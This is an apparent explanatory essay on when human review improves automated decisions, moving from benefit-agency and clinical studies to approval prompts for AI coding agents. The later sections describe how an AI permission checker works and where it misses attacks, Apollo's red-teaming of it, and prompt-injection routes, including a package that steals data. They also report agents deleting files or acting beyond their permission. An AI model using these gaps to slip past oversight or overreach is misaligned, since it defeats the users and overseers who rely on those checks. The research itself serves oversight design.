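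A competent person may still let a machine's errors through. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the machine's answer or make the effort to solve the problem independently. Suppose the person would be right 90% of the time and the machine 85%, and a correct answer is worth €1 to the person. Before counting the effort, solving the problem is worth five cents more on average than accepting the machine's answer. If avoiding the effort is worth more than five cents to the person, they will accept the machine's answer, even though their own is more likely to be right.

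Paying reviewers for accuracy is an expensive way to keep them vigilant. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed rises sharply as the machine improves. A reviewer who earns a bonus for every correct outcome will collect it on most cases without checking. If a check takes effort worth €1 to the reviewer and always finds the error, and the machine errs once in 20 cases, the bonus has to be at least €20 per case for checking to be worthwhile. At one error in 1,000, it has to be at least €1,000. The cost falls if reviewers can tell in advance which cases the machine is likely to get wrong, since they can then save their effort for those.

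The model also covers only a single decision, so any effort the person saves is lost to the organisation. In a busy office, that effort can go into other cases. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity spread over many projects. If the worker judges the AI's capability correctly, a better AI raises total output, because the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI lowers output. If they underrate it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. This suggests that telling people accurately how good the machine is may help more than deliberately limiting its quality.

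The model also omits time pressure and legal constraints. In it, both sides finish investigating before anyone chooses, but the crews over Überlingen had less than a minute. A legal duty to have a person decide can rule out the allocation with the higher payoff.

Finally, in the model, the projects already exist when the work begins. In practice, the machine often selects the options and describes the trade-offs between them. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which builds on Aghion and Tirole, a system that does this can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. A manager who chooses freely among three options may never learn that the system left out a better one. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) suggests signs of how a firm has divided authority: whether the AI's output goes to the worker or to a supervisor, whether workers can act on it themselves,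 and whether there is a procedure for disagreements between person and machine.

### Tests of the fall in effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, so the person always had the final say. Some received AI recommendations that were right about 85% of the time, others received recommendations that were right about 75%, and they knew which they had. The recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on each application, followed the advice more often and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the less accurate AI.

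The gap in accuracy was statistically clear only on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account, and it was weaker on plain right-or-wrong decisions. The experiment supports the model's prediction that people can decide less accurately with a better machine. It does not support the stronger prediction that a middling machine is worse than none, because both groups did better on average than recruiters with no AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI.

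A larger test found the same fall in effort but much less harm. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) paid people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. In the first round, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. More precise information from the AI still did not make them less accurate, because the drop in effort was too small to cancel the benefit of that information.

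The researchers then used these results to design several divisions of the work, and tested them on new participants.

| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its assessment | 74.9% |

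The best designs gave the AI the final say when its stated probability was very high or very low, and left the uncertain cases to people. In the version where people saw the AI's assessment, they decided on statements the AI rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true. Showing them the assessment on those cases added almost nothing. When the AI was confident, people with the final say did harm mainly by overruling it too often, because they trusted their own information too much. Lack of effort, the central problem in the Athey model, mattered less.

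These were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement, and the AI's probabilities had been adjusted to match how often it was right. An overconfident system would decide cases that it should pass to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right on about 86% of the statements when it could search the web. They project that people would still do better on 13.9% of cases, but by so little that the best division of work would hardly beat leaving everything to the AI. The projection relies on how people performed in 2024, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the newer model.

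### What happens when the automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared higher and lower degrees of automation. Nine of them measured how people coped when they had to resume the task by hand. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. More automation also went with a lower perceived workload (−0.24) and a poorer grasp of the situation (−0.29).

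The harm was concentrated where automation goes from analysing information to choosing the action, one of the boundaries between the four stages of a task. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after failure. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and both, including the space-capsule experiment, came from Manzey's group. The method also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, not their size.

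Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked at the other four separately and found little sign of the trade-off. With more automation, airline pilots did better at routine work, one military group did worse, and another showed no difference. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

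*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) describes a test of licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator, with a computer system that helped them carry out procedures. It reports that with more automation, the crews understood the situation better and handled failures no worse. Their workload did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

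In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the computer system that helped the crews kept working, and such a system could well make a plant fault easier to handle. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and it had only eight crews in each condition. In its test of situation awareness, crews had to say which readings were important, not what they currently showed. The crews' ratings also suggested that they felt more detached from the process as automation increased. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion.

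The objection about the valve is hard to avoid, because a test of how people cope with failed automation requires the automation to fail. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the 2014 analysis provides almost no evidence about experienced professionals, so the size of the trade-off for them is unknown. A designer who expects a newly trained person to take over after a failure has better reason to rely on the analysis.

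### Conditions that favour each choice

The case for giving the machine the final say is strongest when its capability exceeds α, the share of the value that the organisation would get from the person's preferred choice. In the model, the machine should then always decide, because even a person making every effort would deliver less. In practice, the machine's stated confidence must also match its past accuracy, and someone must be able to correct its mistakes afterwards. A high volume of decisions strengthens the case if people would otherwise approve proposals without time to read them.

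A person should have the final say when the decision depends on something missing from the machine's data, such as a claimant's intent or an unusual road layout. The person also needs enough time to investigate, interests similar to the organisation's, and a reason to keep investigating when the machine is usually right. If the same person must take over when the automation fails, it is safer for the machine to analyse the situation and the person to choose the action, at least until there is better evidence on professionals.

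Many services can have a person decide some cases and the machine decide the rest. If the benefits agency's system gave reliable confidence scores, the agency could send its five reviewers the 175 least certain proposals each day and let the system decide the other 825. The director would then have to accept responsibility for those 825 stops as automated decisions. If the director will not accept that, or the law forbids it, the agency needs either about 29 reviewers, so that every proposal gets 12 minutes of review, or a system that proposes far fewer stops.

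## Working out what a human check adds to accuracy

Even 29 reviewers with enough time for every case would make mistakes of their own. A check improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it adds. Three numbers are enough to work out when it does.

### The break-even condition

Let *p* be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The reviewer misses a share (1 − *h*) of the wrong actions and spoils a share *f* of the right ones, so the error rate after review is

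(1 − *h*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

This is lower than *p*, the error rate without review, only if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the agency's five reviewers catch 40% of the wrong stops and refuse 2% of the justified ones. The table shows a day's 1,000 proposals, first with the present system and then with an improved one. In the last column, a wrong stop counts five times as much as the refusal of a justified one, because a wrong stop can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

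| | Wrong stops | Justified stops cancelled | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Present system with reviewers | 30 | 19 | 49 | 169 |
| Improved system alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Improved system with reviewers | 12 | about 20 | about 32 | about 80 |

With the present system, five people working all day reduce the total number of errors by one. They reduce the cost of errors far more, because they replace expensive errors with cheap ones. With the improved system, the same reviewers working equally well raise the total from 20 errors to about 32, because they have fewer wrong stops to catch and slightly more justified stops to cancel by mistake.

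If a wrong stop is *c* times as bad as a wrong cancellation, the left side of the condition is multiplied by *c*. When all errors count equally, these reviewers help only if the system is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. When *c* is 5, that threshold falls to about 1%. The choice of *c* can therefore decide whether the review is worth having, so the director should set it openly. The calculation also leaves out the five salaries the review requires.

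Equivalently, review lowers total errors only if more than half of the refusals are right. At present, 20 of the 39 daily refusals are right, but with the improved system only 8 of about 28 would be. If a wrong stop counts five times as much as a wrong refusal, the threshold falls to one in six. The agency can check the share of right refusals by re-examining a day's refusals, which would take one person about eight hours. This would not reveal the wrong stops that the reviewers had missed.

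Justified proposals greatly outnumber wrong ones, so small changes in *f* matter. Cutting it from 2% to 1% would remove about ten errors a day, as many as raising the catch rate from 40% to 60%. Reviewers could spend the full 12 minutes on 175 proposals chosen at random and approve the rest unread. If they judged all 175 correctly, about 41 errors would remain, fewer than the 49 in the table. But all 41 would be wrong stops, so the weighted cost would rise to 206.

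### Automation bias and unwarranted rejection

The calculation treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but both depend on how much the reviewer trusts the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, lowers the catch rate, while rejecting the output without good reason raises the false override rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong.

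The first of those figures is a catch rate, and the second implies a false override rate of 20.3%. The last column below gives the break-even calculation for a system that is wrong 30% of the time, as the simulated system was on those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Catch rate | False override rate | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
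| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

Accepting every suggestion would have produced a 30% error rate. Only the very experienced radiologists beat that, by about one percentage point. If their rates stayed the same, they would add errors to any system that was wrong less than about 28% of the time. But the rates would probably change, and the review warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice.

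The inexperienced radiologists missed four in five of the wrong suggestions and departed from one in five of the correct ones. Telling them to trust the machine less might help them catch more of the wrong suggestions but also lead them to depart from more of the correct ones. They needed to be better at telling the two apart.

*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for France's data protection authority, the CNIL, describes research on both distrust of algorithms and deference to them. In one set of forecasting experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer a human forecast, even when the human's error rate was up to twice as high. In another experiment, doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Bad advice made their diagnoses worse under both labels, so some apparent deference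 to machines may come from people seeing any advice before forming their own view.

### People, AI and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

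People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Anyone deciding whether to add a human reviewer to an automated system needs to know how the two together compare with the system alone. Studies that report only how much AI helped people don't include that comparison.

The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks, both from one research team, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To raise the AI's score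 from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors.

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results mostly concern arrangements like the agency's. On average, showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. People and AI together did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions, but their gain in content creation over the better of the two alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

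The typical experiment gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. Participants typically did about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without being told the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which people were told the outcome of each case. When people had the AI's explanations but not the outcomes, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people had both explanations and outcomes, the combination tended to do better (0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero.

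No experiment in the set deliberately varied this feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Even so, the benefits agency could at least send reviewers the results of objections to the stops they approved.

Newer studies have mixed results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether court rulings of the kind made when a defendant does not respond met a series of requirements. The AI did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people working with the AI did better than the AI alone on most of them. This differs from the earlier pattern, in which adding people to a more accurate system made the results worse. People caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and they gained more from correct advice than they lost to incorrect advice. Dividing a ruling into separate requirements may have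 made errors easier to find, although the result does not establish that.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results for cases where the AI most needs help. On 122 items for which the AI had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items it got right, with no clear gain on the others. When people rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. At the benefits agency, refusing a wrong stop is enough to correct it, but a reviewer who must replace a wrong diagnosis or faulty code also has to find the right one.

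### When people may adjust the machine's answer

Organisations may add a human check to make an automated system acceptable. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested how this affects accuracy. In their online experiment, 292 people, many of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. They chose between estimates from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the chosen estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

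People who could not adjust the algorithm's estimate chose to use it 66% of the time. The option to adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in their predictions, but it also made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentile ranks without adjustment and 18.0 with it.

The loss is small, but the pattern of corrections is worrying. Participants adjusted only 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 ranks out, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst estimates. They changed 63% of the estimates overall, so they were hardly approving them blindly. But they saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the algorithm and received no feedback, which left them little basis for recognising a bad estimate.

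Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates, in a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others had a "fair" AI that left them out. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

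The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and people who used it discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

Yet these people often overrode the AI, though this did not remove the discrimination. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

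The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the discrimination, because their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed and most would have earned more by always following either AI. The experiment therefore cannot separate people who failed to notice the discrimination from people who noticed it and put their earnings first. Participants who volunteered for follow-up interviews placed their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

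### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

An organisation may also want to know how much its reviewer influences what happens. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of this influence called causal responsibility, which is separate from having to answer for the outcome.

The measure uses entropy, written *H*, which is the amount of uncertainty about a result:

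*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. If *X* is the final action and *Y* is the machine's output, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known. When the person chooses the final action, their share in it is

*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The share is 0 if the machine's output always determines the action and 1 if the output has no effect on it.

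For example, suppose a machine marks half of a factory's parts as defective, and an inspector overrules it one time in ten, equally often in each direction. The factory still rejects half of the parts, so *H*(*X*) is 1. Given the machine's verdict, there is still a 10% chance that the final decision is the opposite, so *H*(*X*|*Y*) is 0.47. The inspector's share is then 47%. If the inspector overruled the machine only once in 100 parts, the share would be 8%.

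All of those disagreements could be mistakes, because the formula measures influence whether or not it improves the result. The reviewers' share also depends on which cases the calculation includes. If it includes only the agency's 1,000 proposals, their share would be 100%, because the machine's output is "stop" every time and so cannot explain which stops they refuse. If the agency pays 100,000 people and the calculation includes them all, the share falls to about 3%, because the system has already decided that 99,000 payments will continue and no reviewer looks at those.

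Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tried the measure on 60 students. The students sorted rectangles by length, as if inspecting factory parts, while a red or green light showed a system's verdict. Some of them could judge only about 69% of the items correctly alone but worked with a system that was right on 87%. Their share would have been 12% if they had used the system as well as possible, but it was 46%, and they would have done better by following the light every time. Judged by its influence, their involvement was substantial, but it made the results worse.

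The measure describes an average over many cases under stable conditions. It cannot settle how far a reviewer caused one particular wrongful stop.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Defenders of human review can reply that correcting errors is only part of its purpose. *Humans in the Loop*, a summary of a legal paper, lists correction as one of nine possible roles for the person. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as aspects of fairness. Barot argues that some decisions, such as those in the justice system, require people to consider social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods.

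The reply is most persuasive when the reviewer can learn something the machine cannot. At the benefits agency, a reviewer might phone a claimant and find that the wages on file belong to someone with the same name. This would improve accuracy, but auditors who take the correct answer from the same file the system used would count the reviewer's correction as a false override. In the experiment with maths scores, people had no way to obtain further facts, so its result is weak evidence about reviewers who do.

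The agency could find out by having reviewers record the fact behind each refusal and whether the system already had it. An independent check could then show how often each kind of refusal was right. If refusals based on new facts are usually right and those based on rereading the file usually are not, reviewers should spend their time making enquiries.

A field trial could measure the effects on people's lives. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection trial that randomly selected which households' algorithmic risk scores were shown to social workers. It aimed to measure effects on children as well as on the workers' decisions. A benefits agency could randomly assign proposed stops to its usual review or to one that includes a conversation with the claimant, then compare wrongful stops, successful objections and unpaid rent in the two groups.

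Giving people reasons and a hearing may matter even when the decision stays the same, because they can understand what happened and have a chance to contest it. The agency could check whether a review provides this by asking claimants afterwards why their payment stopped and whether anyone had considered their answer. It should also check whether hearings ever change a decision, because staff who must follow the computer's rules, as in Michigan, may have little room to act on what they hear.

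Fairness can also conflict with measured accuracy. When the Joint Research Centre's team removed gender and nationality from its hiring model, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5%. A reviewer who corrected for the same discrimination might score lower on accuracy while doing what the organisation wanted. The organisation can avoid this by counting discriminatory decisions as errors and deciding in advance how heavily to weight them.

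All of this takes time, and at 2.1 minutes per case, the agency's reviewers can hardly phone a claimant, let alone hold a hearing. The agency therefore cannot use those benefits to justify its current review.

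## When people approve an AI agent's actions one by one

The benefits agency's reviewers decide cases as their job, but programmers who use an AI coding agent have to review its actions in the middle of their own work. They may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

The agent uses tools to read and edit files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Before a command runs, the software around the agent can pause and show an *approval prompt*, a request for a person to allow that one action. The programmer can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and turn off prompts for similar commands. After a refusal, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

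The agent executes the command, but the programmer has formal authority over it because it cannot run without their consent. Whether they have real authority depends on whether they can tell what the command will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, which gives the user little to judge it by.

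The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever that script contains. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had allowed all actions without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt had given them too little information. A few reports involved both.

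An approval prompt can also show what a command would change. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in an isolated environment and reports what the command changed. In one test, the user asked the agent to run a supplied tool that would copy a project to a staging directory, where programmers prepare software for release. The tool also replaced a source file with a comment. The command matched the user's request, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

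### How users respond to the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. It calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Users approved 97% of the commands, an override rate of 3%. As at the benefits agency, a rate that low could mean either that the machine is reliable or that the reviewers are inattentive, and most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so programmers can compare it with what they wanted. A single command is often too small a part of the work to compare in this way.

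This suggests that it matters whether people review plans or individual actions, but the 39% doesn't measure how often reviewers catch harm. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and the agent can still choose a harmful command while following a good plan.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

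Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but people may overestimate how careful they are.

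### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI system that reviews actions in place of the user.

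The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points and interrupted that person throughout the session. The real gain may be smaller, because people have less reason to look when they know a check will back them up, as in the model by Athey and colleagues.

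A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they refused only six. If the trials were independent of one another, a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments. Some commands probably looked harmless, so both the testers and the check missed them.

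The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Some of that fall may reflect differences between the people who saw many prompts and those who saw few. Fatigue during the session cannot be the main explanation for the testers' poor result, because they approved five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

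The experiment does not distinguish testers who did not read the command from those who read it but did not understand it. Fewer prompts might help the first group, while the second would need a clearer explanation of what the command does.

### How the automatic check works

In August 2026, Anthropic made the check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

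In the design that Anthropic first described, Claude Code allows many actions without a check: uses of read-only tools, actions covered by the user's narrower permission rules, and edits to files inside the project. A language model checks everything else in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

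The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the checking model to approve an action, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page. It also removes useful evidence. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the checking model cannot look up whose job it is.

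Anthropic tested an early version of a two-stage check on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%.

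By the same break-even condition as for a human reviewer, a check with these final rates reduces the total number of errors only if more than about one action in 200 is dangerous. If allowing a dangerous action is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the check reduces the total harm from errors if more than about one action in 21,000 is dangerous. Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent tries another route.

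In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later spent two weeks attacking the check with synthetic examples. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, but the check also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld. It caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work would be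 different.

If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user is then like Bainbridge's plant operator, who takes over only when something has gone wrong. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions, so the user may have a lot to catch up on.

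### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. Its testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm anything of theirs. Programmers protecting their own code might look harder. But they would not think they were being evaluated, and many real mistakes are less obvious than the planted commands. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of any particular programmer's catch rate, though the gap between the testers and the check is too large to dismiss.

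Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

Nobody assigned these sessions to the two modes at random. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to manual review for that work. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more chances for serious harm. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from differences in the work rather than in the review.

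Anthropic commissioned another test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. With the check on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even when permission checks were bypassed, so the check had little to prevent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation. The post describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package, which then steals data. Willison doubts that any such check could stop this attack, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

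### Limits that the user never stated

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with planted commands, but two have tested the check on harder material. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Of the actions that went too far, 81% got through. One reason was that the check never examined edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. It also missed 70.3% of the actions that it did examine and that went too far. Ji and colleagues say their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

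Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the LLM-based permission checks in three coding agents on the same tasks. The checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. They were not clearly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the check let it delete another person's files.

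The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which area, owner and project the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the checks now missed 8% in Claude Code, 20% in Qwen Code and 20–26% in Codex, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

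The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, unlike those a busy user would often write. Even so, the result shows that a user can contribute facts the check has no other way to get, such as that a colleague owns the files. These tests had no human reviewers, so we do not know how often users would have used such facts at an approval prompt. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show this either, because its commands were dangerous no matter who owned the files.

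### Handing the decision back

Stating limits in advance only helps if people are willing to commit to them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of errands and travel. Seven, such as reading the person's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

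| Who handled permission | Share of the overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 39.6% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until the assistant asked. When it did ask, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions.

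In Yan's study, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people approved them 46% of the time. If the model had blocked those actions itself, none would have gone through, though it would also have blocked three actions that the task required. The coding agent Claude Code normally blocks the actions its check flags instead of asking the user, which avoids such mistaken approvals. However, the prompts in Yan's study described the actions in neutral terms, and a clear warning might have led to more refusals.

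These people blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, possibly because they read plain descriptions of familiar actions or because they saw at most 18 prompts. The harm was also milder, and some people may have welcomed the extra help. For example, more than four in five of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

Asking reviewers to approve every action can be worse than asking them to approve fewer, if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model in which each request tires the reviewer, but it did not test people. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the model. Yan's results don't support it over a short session, because people who saw ten prompts were no stricter about the seven overreaching actions than people who saw all 18.

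### Whether supervising agents erodes the ability to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm goes beyond fatigue in a single session. A supervisor needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about each request, and they argue that extended use of AI gives people less practice at all three. In their account, current designs make supervision harder still, because users must pursue their own goal while judging a fast stream of actions as the agent presents them. As users become less able to judge the actions, they approve more of them by habit.

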